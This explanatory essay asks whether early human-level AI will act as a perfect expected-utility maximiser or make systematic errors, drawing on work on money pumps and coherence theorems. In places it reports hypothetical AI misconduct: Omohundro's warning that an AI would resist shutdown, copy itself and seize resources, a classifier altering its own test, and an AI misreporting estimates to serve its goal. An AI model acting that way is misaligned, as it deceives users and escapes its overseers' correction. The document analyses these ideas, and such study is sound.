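# Will the first human-level AI systems reason perfectly or make systematic errors?

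## What does it mean for an AI to be a perfect optimiser or to make systematic errors?

Human-level AI is an AI system roughly as capable as people across most cognitive work, though possibly much better at some tasks and worse at others. Anyone who plans for such a system has to assume something about how it will make decisions. A common assumption, drawn from economics and decision theory, is that the system will be a perfect optimiser, which has goals and always picks the best available means to them. The alternative is that it will reason well about most things and badly about some, as people do, perhaps with mistakes that no person would make. People could predict a perfect optimiser's decisions by working out what would best serve its goals, but to predict a flawed reasoner's decisions they would also need to know its flaws.

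### Expected utility

The formal version of the perfect optimiser is the expected utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the act with the highest probability-weighted value. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Half of £10 minus half of £4 is £3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Expected utility theory replaces money with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, and replaces the objective odds with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*,

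EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) U(s,a)

The sum is over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(s) is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and U(s,a) is the utility of doing *a* in that state.

Suppose someone leaving the house thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is a nuisance, so it has a utility of only 6, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain falls to 30%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so they leave it.

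Nobody needs to find this arithmetic inside the machine. Bales separates a system that explicitly calculates expected utilities from one that merely acts as if it did, and for prediction the behaviour is enough. Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** it can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
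- **Continuity:** if it ranks B between A and C, it will give up B for a gamble on A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third thing dilutes both.

In this literature, an agent is coherent if it satisfies these axioms and those of probability. An agent that violates them may accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

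A maximiser can still be wrong about the world. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian pointed out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation depends on the agent's own beliefs. A perfect maximiser takes the coin bet above, even though it loses £4 half the time. The axioms also don't restrict what the agent's goal is, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy all of them.

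### Why no real agent meets the standard

Computing the best action takes time, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. Tic-tac-toe is trivial in this sense, but chess is not. They remark that a chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Under tournament rules, it would run out of time and lose.

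Perfect reasoning is hard partly because it takes time, and partly because the axioms of probability commit an agent to every logical consequence of what it already believes. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in the 1960s. Someone required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the axioms, even if the computation cost more than the prize and it was more sensible to guess.

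Requiring an AI only to behave as if it maximises expected utility does not avoid the computational problem. Bales reports an argument by van Rooij and others that an agent which always behaved this way would have to have solved the same intractable problem by some other route. He replies that an agent can describe the world more coarsely, which makes the calculations manageable, or can approximate the ideal, and that the theory may then still be a good, if imperfect, model of the agent. This is a fair reply, but an approximation that is good on average can still fail badly in particular cases, and for safety we would want to know which cases and whether the errors are always in the same direction.

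### Rationality under limits

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition of a rational agent. The usual starting point is bounded rationality, which means making decisions with limited time, memory, computation and information. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace "economic man", who has clear and voluminous knowledge, stable preferences and great skill in calculation, with an agent that has the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Such an agent can set a level of aspiration and take the first option that reaches it, which Simon called satisficing. For example, a seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price for a house takes the first offer of at least that much rather than waiting for the best possible one. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two middle-game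 chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. He cut the number to fewer than 100 by looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, but a search that discards so many variations will sometimes miss the best move.

Simon's account describes how limited agents cope, but it gives no general standard for how well they could do. Russell and Subramanian supplied one, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same hardware in the same environment. The standard applies to programs rather than individual actions because designers control programs. They illustrate it with a mail-sorting machine. Suppose the machine has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fixed deadline of six seconds, the bounded-optimal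 program runs only the five-second procedure, because the seven-second one would finish too late. Every finite machine has at least one bounded-optimal program, since at least one program must be the best it can run. That program can still make systematic errors. For example, the five-second procedure might misread the same style of handwriting every time. Engineers or a training process may also fail to find the best program.

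*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned this standard for designing machines into a method for explaining how people think. It defines the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, as the one that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected disutility of the thinking. The researcher states the problem that part of the mind has to solve, assumes which mental operations are available and how much time or effort each takes, and derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against effort. The researcher then tests the procedure's predictions against behaviour and revises the assumptions. Some cognitive biases, the systematic departures from logic and probability that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s, then look like the result of using limited mental resources efficiently. For example, a person with little attention to spare may do well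 to consider mainly the best and worst outcomes, and will therefore fear flying and buy lottery tickets. Lieder and Griffiths do not claim that people always strike the best balance, because evolution and learning are also limited. In one set of experiments they cite, people judging noisy visual evidence gathered more of it than was worth their time.

The same reasoning gives a modest reason to expect machines to make unfamiliar mistakes. A computer's working memory differs from a human's, and arithmetic is easier for a computer. Machines may therefore benefit from different shortcuts than we do, and the errors those shortcuts cause may differ too.

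### Four kinds of failure

When an AI system gives a wrong answer or does something its designers did not want, the cause may be random error, systematic error, ignorance or a wrong goal. People often confuse these causes, which need different remedies.

Suppose two programs estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One answers 90 or 110 with equal chance, and the other always answers 110. Every answer from either program is off by 10, so both have a mean squared error of 100. The first program makes only random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next and tend to cancel when its answers are averaged. The average of 100 independent answers has an expected squared error of 1. The second program makes a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so its answers average 110 no matter how many are taken. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded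 Rationality*, illustrates the difference with shots at a target, where one group is scattered around the centre and another is packed tightly off to one side.

Averaging cannot help the constant program, but anyone who knows the pattern can correct it more easily than the other program, because subtracting 10 always gives the right answer. Someone who knows the pattern could also profit every time by trading against its estimates. Systematic errors in real reasoners tend to be conditional, which makes them harder to notice. For example, people who are given an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity tend to make estimates closer to that number, a bias called anchoring, so the size and direction of their error depend on the number.

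A reasoner can give wrong answers out of ignorance, with no fault in its reasoning. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment written largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence would not know the exact number, but people should not expect to be able to predict that its guess will be 10% too high. More information corrects errors caused by ignorance, but it may not correct a bias, which can survive any amount of evidence if the reasoner handles all of it in the same skewed way.

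The remaining case is a program that correctly calculates the value as 100 but reports 110 because a high figure serves its goal, as it might when estimating the price of a house for the seller. Its answers match those of the constant program, so no number of them will tell the two apart. Their answers might differ if circumstances change so that a low figure serves the goal better. A competent agent with the wrong goal would then report 90, while a program with a fixed upward bias would still report 110.

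Experimenters do not always distinguish mistakes from pursuit of the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts, and describes the consistent part as pursuit of the wrong objective. But if a model always picks the same wrong answer to a science question, a misconception is the more likely explanation. The measurement separates consistent failures from erratic ones, but a consistent failure could still result from either a mistake or a wrong goal.

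### What "early human-level" covers

Bales does not rely on a single quantity called general intelligence, since human cognition may be a set of distinct skills. In that case, some comparisons between minds will be vague, but others will be clear enough. People, for example, are more cognitively capable than chickens on any reasonable weighting of those skills. His threshold is loose, requiring only that AI systems do creative, scientific, economic, political and military cognitive work in a way roughly comparable to humans. "Early" systems are the first to reach that threshold, before anyone has had long to refine them.

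A system could reach human level with a very uneven profile. If the skills are distinct, progress in one need not bring progress in another, and strength in mathematics can offset poor judgement about people when someone assesses whether the system is "roughly comparable" overall. Developers also have limited time and effort. Bales argues that work on making a system's preferences more coherent could instead improve its grasp of financial markets, which developers may well prefer. Some apparent gaps will come from the test rather than the system. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn that a competent system can look incompetent when a task is badly matched to its constraints, and the same applies to tests of people.

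### Where the disagreement lies

The strongest claim with serious defenders is that sufficiently capable AI will make no significant error that people can predict. Hardly anyone claims that it will be literally perfect. Arbital calls an agent "efficient" relative to you, in some domain, if you cannot systematically predict any real error it will make there. The argument is that the agent can also follow any reasoning that lets you foresee an error, and so can correct the error itself. The model for this is share prices, which often turn out to have been wrong, although nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in the largest American companies a month ahead.

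Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the same argument but concedes that perfect coherence takes more computation than any bounded agent has. Such an agent may give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem and a helpful lemma together, because the lemma suggests a proof. This is incoherent, since two statements together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The entry therefore limits its claim to large violations that people could specify in advance. If people can compute these violations easily, so can the agent, and if they do real damage, they are worth removing. The entry allows for incoherence that doesn't leave the agent worse off, and for powerful systems that run fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and cannot modify themselves.

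Other writers expect systematic errors to last. Bales argues that the disadvantages of complete coherence would probably outweigh its benefits, so the pressure to build competent systems will not produce it. He expects that pressure to make systems somewhat more coherent, especially in situations they are likely to meet and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. His argument removes one reason to expect perfection but does not show which errors will remain. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish biases that a model absorbs from human data from irrational behaviour that originates in its architecture. Biases absorbed from human data should look familiar, but there is no obvious reason why errors that come from the architecture should.

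Hägele and colleagues expect that as capable AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures will be mostly erratic. They expect AI to cause the equivalent of industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, repeating a task and combining the answers would remove much of the danger wherever the task can safely be repeated.

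These expectations are partly compatible. A single system could fail erratically on long tasks and have a fixed bias on short ones. It could also have a systematic error that nobody has found, which would not contradict the claim about predictable errors until somebody found it. The question would then be whether the system or its developers would remove the error before it did harm.

Whether an agent makes predictable errors also depends on the domain and the observer. According to Arbital, an agent that is efficient in every domain, relative to all of humanity, is almost surely a superintelligence, so this standard is well above human level. A commenter on the entry objected that most arguments about AI risk need only a system that is smarter than people in some ways, and the respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. An early human-level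 system might be efficient at chess and contract law but make predictable errors elsewhere. Whether those errors would last depends on how much pressure competition, training and adversaries put on the system to correct them.

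## Does the risk of being exploited push capable AI towards perfect rationality?

Nobody wants to build or buy an AI system that would accept a money pump's losing trades. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that capable AI will therefore end up with preferences that satisfy the axioms, and will act as if it maximised expected utility, whatever it was like at the start. If they are right, people can use expected utility theory to predict the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

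The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improving systems converge on a single architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. In a talk on the website of Self-Aware Systems (2007), he applied this to neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers alike. Self-improvement would remove a system's irrationalities and its vulnerabilities, meaning places where it risked loss or death, until only a rational economic agent was left. He thought such an agent could be dangerous. Omohundro (2008) warned that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

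Omohundro's argument assumes that the system changes itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a version that doesn't require self-modification, since programmers or a training process could remove the exploitable preferences.

### Taxi rides and a two-cent switch

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, adapts Omohundro's example of a traveller with circular preferences. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, they pay $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose and $50 for a third back to Berkeley. They have spent $150 to return to where they started, and may make the same trip again.

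These preferences violate transitivity. Each ride takes the traveller somewhere they would rather be, so no single ride looks like a mistake to them. Spending $150 on the trip leaves them worse off only because they also have a consistent preference for money, or for something money can buy.

Yudkowsky's other example, the Allais paradox, concerns independence, the axiom about diluting two options equally. When experimenters offer people either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. When they offer other people either a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most choose the 9% chance of $5 million.

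Each choice seems reasonable, but no utility function fits both. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Anyone who takes the certain million must have

U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

and anyone who prefers the 9% chance of $5 million must have

0.09 × U($5m) > 0.1 × U($1m)

Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by ten gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

To turn this inconsistency into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings. Two ten-sided dice then produce a number from 00 to 99, and the prize depends on the number and the setting:

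| Roll | Switch at A | Switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| 00–89 | nothing | nothing |
| 90 | $1 million | nothing |
| 91–99 | $1 million | $5 million |

The switch starts at A. A player with the usual preferences pays one cent to move it to B, because they prefer B's 9% chance of $5 million to A's 10% chance of $1 million. If the first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9, A now pays $1 million for certain and B offers a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. They have lost two cents and the switch is where it started. If the first die comes up anything else, they win nothing under either setting and have wasted one cent. Either way, they end up poorer than if they had left the switch alone.

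Yudkowsky notes that experimenters can reliably get inconsistent preferences from people in the laboratory, especially if they hide the circularity among other questions. So human-level intelligence does not remove such preferences by itself. The argument has to be that the way people build AI systems, or the systems' own efforts, will remove them.

### What Yudkowsky concludes

An agent can stop paying for circular taxi rides without studying decision theory. It can notice that it has lost $150 and try something else. Its programmers may object to the expense, and a training process that rewards good results will favour behaviour that avoids the wasted rides. As the Arbital entry points out, all of these pressures come from the wasted money, so nobody has to recognise the underlying preferences as irrational.

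Yudkowsky concludes only that people will be unable to predict any large violation of coherence that leaves the agent worse off. The agent could still make errors that people notice only afterwards, or that nobody can find with the computing power available.

He also finds a stronger conclusion plausible, that advanced agents will strictly obey some bounded version of Bayesian rationality that allows for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. But nobody knows what that version would be, so he advises basing practical conclusions on the claim about prediction.

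Besides harmless incoherence and fixed algorithms that cannot modify themselves, the entry contains several other loopholes. One is that a process might produce capable agents without removing some particular form of incoherence. The flaw would last only if the agent also left it in place when trying to improve itself. This loophole seems especially relevant to systems that developers train on a limited range of tasks, because training would not remove a flaw that never hurts performance on those tasks.

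Something better than probability theory and decision theory may also exist. Yudkowsky thinks humans have not been around long enough to rule this out. An agent that used the better theory might violate the familiar axioms without losing anything. But people could predict a specific violation only if they knew the better theory and it led to something like the circular taxi trip.

The last step of the argument also has a gap. Yudkowsky argues that because people cannot predict any specific violation of coherence, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knows of no relevant case where this goes wrong, but he allows that one could exist. The agent may still make errors that people cannot predict, and a safety engineer would want to allow for them.

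All of this applies only to agents that have come under strong and general optimisation pressure. Yudkowsky put the probability that a relevant powerful agent will have come under such pressure at 75%. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect this, each sufficient on its own: the practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve such pressure, and a powerful agent would probably apply it to itself. The fixed algorithms mentioned above could still be exceptions, but only if someone also prevented them from creating other agents.

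"Optimised" is used loosely here. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map is already highly optimised, but only for that job, so the argument depends heavily on the word "general". A developer could select very hard for programming skill while putting almost no pressure on how the system ranks cities. The 75% figure also limits the argument, which cannot by itself justify more than 75% confidence in a conclusion that depends on this premise. Yudkowsky himself advises developers not to make a safety plan depend on coherence unless they have further safeguards.

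### Is there a money pump for every axiom?

Bales tests the argument that human-level AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, which he acknowledges is simpler and bolder than Yudkowsky's own view. The argument has three premises: agents that violate any of the four axioms are open to a money pump, human-level AI will not be exploitable in this way, and knowing that a system acts like an expected utility maximiser helps people predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three, but for each he looks for a weaker claim that might hold.

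The taxi rides are a money pump for transitivity, and the switch is one for independence. That leaves completeness and continuity.

According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent violates this axiom if, for example, it ranks A above B and B above C but won't give up B for a gamble between A and C, however likely A is. Suppose such an agent also prefers A minus a penny to B. Because it prefers B to the gamble, it will pay a penny to exchange the gamble for a guaranteed A. It will pay that penny whether the risk of C is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still.

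Bales doubts that a capable system would have to avoid what he calls quasi-exploitation, in which an agent makes a trade that looks unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss, because it removes a real risk. Imagine an AI designed to promote wellbeing that treats suffering as worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so give up a fixed amount to reduce the chance of this, however slightly. A fraudster might then ask it for £100 in return for an infinite benefit. But the system would have to consider whether giving £100 to somebody who may be lying is the best way to pursue infinite value, and it probably isn't.

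In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) says that Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. This seems to contradict Bales, but Bales takes his penny example from the same book, so he and Thornley seem to differ mainly over what counts as a money pump. Bales is right if a money pump has to involve a guaranteed loss.

The wider argument is not much weaker without the continuity axiom. Bales points out that mathematicians have formal models of agents that don't need it, and that a modeller could also keep it as a simplifying assumption. But a model with fewer axioms places fewer limits on behaviour, so it may predict less.

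AI safety writers have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one, unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that violating the axioms leads to losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Anyone who expects AI systems to have complete preferences therefore needs a separate argument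 for it.

An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls preferential gaps. Adding a dollar to one option can help tell a preferential gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

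A trader could try to exploit this gap. Suppose the person starts with the egg and a dollar. They don't prefer this to the album, so they might swap it for the album. They don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so they might swap again, losing a dollar for nothing. However, their preferences don't require them to make either swap. Thornley suggests that they follow a rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

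The rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. Thornley also shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can take its later choices into account when making earlier ones. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so without completeness the arguments for those axioms are weaker too.

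The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responded to Thornley's essay with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and no circular series of switches takes money from it overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it will not pay to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, whereas expected utility theory requires much more. Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

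Bales has doubts about Thornley's objection. He wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his own purpose, though he doesn't develop the point. His view has some merit, because a person who refuses the egg and keeps the album looks to an observer just like a person who prefers the album. The observer can tell the difference only by also seeing what the person does when they have never been offered the egg with a dollar. In that case, a person who doesn't prefer the album may be willing to swap it for the egg.

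Thornley's rule resembles some older replies to money pumps. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) describes longstanding objections that an agent with circular preferences can avoid exploitation without giving those preferences up. The traveller, for example, might remember the last trip and refuse to get into the third taxi. Levy argues that similar objections apply to a newer money pump that seemed to avoid them. Pressure against being exploited can likewise change how an AI system trades without making its preferences any more consistent.

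### Would a capable system need to be immune?

Bales accepts that AI systems will be under a lot of pressure to be competent. Developers will work hard on them, the more capable systems will attract money and further development, and AI will probably help to improve later systems. But he thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits.

Companies operate under intense competition, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members and three options. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Democracies can show the same pattern over time, as governments with different preferences replace each other. These institutions survive, so either such inconsistencies rarely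 do them much harm or voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

These examples are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion than against the bolder one. A board that kept paying to replace X with Z, Z with Y, and Y with X would soon notice the expense, and the chair could refuse to hold another vote. The board's preferences would still be inconsistent, but it would stop losing money in this predictable way. Boards are therefore evidence that competition can leave inconsistent preferences in place, but not that it leaves obvious and expensive losses in place.

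Bales also questions whether greater intelligence makes an agent more consistent. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can form preferences about finer details, so it has more preferences to keep consistent and more trouble noticing when they conflict. Bales does not regard this as decisive, and it may not apply to machines, but it is a reason not to assume that consistency grows with intelligence.

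Immunity to exploitation matters less than it first appears because a weakness does no harm until something exploits it. To run a money pump, somebody usually has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the necessary offers. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Ordinary events could also lead an agent into a losing series of choices without any adversary, but to avoid this it would only need protection against the events it is likely to meet. AI systems may be more exposed than people in one respect, because an adversary who obtained a system's source code might find its exploitable preferences much more easily. Bales mentions this possibility but does not explore it.

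Consistent preferences also don't protect against most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Employers use economic power, fraudsters lie, countries threaten force, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Someone could still try these methods on an AI with perfectly consistent preferences.

The investor's advantage shows that a coherent agent can still make systematic errors. Suppose an AI always overestimates house prices by 10%. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms and its beliefs can obey the laws of probability, so no series of trades will guarantee it a loss regardless of what the houses turn out to be worth. But someone who knows the market can repeatedly sell it houses for more than they are worth. Money pumps exploit only agents whose preferences and beliefs don't fit together, so even if the argument from exploitation worked completely,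 it would not rule out errors of this kind. That would require the separate argument that a capable agent can correct any error that people can foresee.

Making an AI fully immune to exploitation takes computation and development effort that could go into other abilities. Bales describes a less obvious drawback, which arises if an AI shapes the training of its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences has to lack at least one of these preferences. It might prefer A to C, for example, and be willing to pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse. An AI with cyclic preferences may therefore have a reason not to give its successor transitive ones.

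The research group AI Impacts has tried to say when the danger of exploitation would actually change an agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is Katja Grace, lists roughly four conditions for an agent that outsiders leave alone:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if this depends on how all its preferences fit together.
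- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become more coherent.
- It is in a position to alter its own preferences.

An agent with circular preferences might not meet the condition about motivation. It approves of each taxi ride, so it might infer that there is nothing wrong with losing $150 on three good rides. Developers could correct the preferences from outside, but they would mainly want the system's preferences to match their own, and AI Impacts finds it less clear that they would have reason to care about coherence as well. It concludes that there is generally an incentive towards coherence, but that for all anyone knows this incentive may often be too weak to matter.

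### Does "maximising expected utility" rule anything out?

Bales argues that even if an AI does act as if it maximised expected utility, this alone would not help anyone predict what it will do, because every possible pattern of behaviour fits that description.

Suppose an agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to have circular preferences. But an observer can say that it values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. With those utilities, the agent gets what it wants each time. An observer can describe any agent as a perfect maximiser in this way, by assigning a positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else.

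Shah made this the basis of an influential objection in 2018. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches, but it is not goal-directed in any ordinary sense. It does not gather resources or resist being switched off, the behaviours that worried Omohundro. So even a proof that advanced AI must look like an expected utility maximiser would not show that it will pursue goals, let alone dangerous ones. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed systems, but he argued that the reasons to expect this have to come from facts about people and how they develop AI, not from the theorems.

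Bales cites work on the argument by another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, who traced the difficulty to what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the traveller who pays $150 to return to Berkeley has wasted the money. But many reasonable goals concern more than one moment. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in any single year may not show whether they succeeded. For such goals, an outcome has to be a whole history of the world. The taxi trip then makes sense too, because the traveller may prefer histories in which they go round in circles.

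Even the snapshot view is hard to apply to real cases, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to Berkeley slightly older and with memories of the trip. People usually ignore such details when judging whether someone is consistent, but the axioms do not specify which details to ignore. Ngo concluded that it would be better to ask directly how goal-directed a system is than to use formal coherence to predict real behaviour, though he admitted that this is a matter of judgement.

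The same freedom affects the dispute over completeness. The person who refuses the egg because they once had the egg and a dollar is not an expected utility maximiser if the only outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar, but can count as one if outcomes also include what they have previously turned down.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) tries to explain this connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI systems that have preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Suppose one of them is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will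 probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. So it will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps rotating through three chief executives with different priorities, who each undo some of the others' work. An agent that stops working against itself in this way will look more goal-directed.

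Training gives another reason to discount the strangest utility functions. A developer who scores a system on its results will give a low score to a strategy that spends $150 and ends up where it started, even though some utility function would justify it. The score determines what counts as a loss, so training tends to remove behaviour that is wasteful by that standard.

These are good replies, but they rely on assumptions about what AI systems will care about and how people will train them, which is what Shah said the argument needed. Bales similarly thinks expected utility theory is informative only when we can say which utility functions an AI is likely to have. We might infer this from current training methods, or argue that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. We would also need to constrain the system's beliefs, since a strange enough set of probabilities can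 justify almost any action. Someone who already knew this much about a system's goals might not learn much more from the theory. Bales would still keep it as one of several models that each supply a little evidence.

### Where the pressure is strongest

The risk of exploitation creates real pressure towards consistency, but the argument does not show that capable AI will be perfectly rational. If an inconsistency repeatedly makes a system lose something that it or its developers care about, and they can fix it easily, they probably will. Bales suggests that because AI systems will operate among humans, they may become immune mainly to exploitation that humans can carry out. A system could then seem coherent in most of its dealings with people, much as Yudkowsky predicted, and still be inconsistent elsewhere. Limiting coherence in this way would also save a lot of computation.

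The risk of being exploited is likely to have more effect on an AI that buys and sells for a large company. It would deal with thousands of strangers, some of whom would look for weaknesses and share what they found. The losses would appear in the accounts, and a simple rule against selling something and then immediately buying it back at a higher price would prevent many of them. People would probably soon be unable to find a money pump that works on such an AI.

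The pressure is much weaker on decisions that a system makes rarely or only once. Nobody can lead an agent through a series of trades when there is only one trade, and without repeated losses, developers have nothing to notice and training has nothing to correct. Bales adds that training mainly shapes behaviour in situations similar to those in training, so unfamiliar decisions would also get less correction. Some of the decisions that matter most for safety are rare or unfamiliar, such as how to weigh a small chance of an irreversible disaster against a likely gain, and a system that nobody can exploit in the market could still have inconsistent preferences about them.

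## Would an AI that can change itself repair its own errors?

People keep many of their biases partly because they cannot edit their own brains. An AI system is software, so one that could rewrite its code, retrain itself or design its replacement might be able to remove its own faults. Omohundro expected this. If he is right, the errors of the first human-level systems may not matter for long.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger named this expectation the convergent rationality thesis in the post *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* (Krueger, 2019). The thesis is that sufficiently capable systems tend to become more rational as they learn or modify themselves. Krueger doubts it, but he thinks that many disagreements about the risks of AI depend on whether people believe it.

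### Does self-improvement have a limit?

*Why will an AGI be rational?*, another online post, argues briefly for the thesis. If each agent in a series designs the next, the series should eventually settle on an agent that doesn't want to change itself. That agent is unlikely to have inconsistent plans. Suppose an agent prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. It can foresee that in 30 days it will abandon its plan to wait for the £110, so it has a reason to rewrite itself now.

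The post concedes that an irrational design could also be stable, for instance if the agent was strongly averse to correcting its own irrationality. It dismisses such designs as artificial and rare, and concludes that most series will end in rationality unless their starting point is special. This is the weakest step, because developers and their training methods determine the starting point. If they tend to produce systems that self-improve into a flawed but stable design, it doesn't matter how rare such designs are in general.

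Krueger gives the example of a program that learns to classify data. Some of the data is ambiguous, so the program can't reach perfect accuracy just by predicting better. But it could score 100% if it altered the test so that every example belonged to the same class. According to a strong version of the thesis, the program would begin to do this if it had enough capacity and training pressure. Krueger says that in his experience ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. When a reader asked for an example, he cited unpublished work and a similar experiment in a workshop paper. This evidence is thin, and the programs were far below human level.

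He suggests that imperfect agents may become more rational up to a limit that self-improvement cannot cross. He compares this to the ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one will never reach ω, the first ordinal after all the finite ones. To reach ω + 1 by adding one, they have to start at ω. Similarly, an agent might need to have a certain kind of rationality already before it could see any reason to acquire it.

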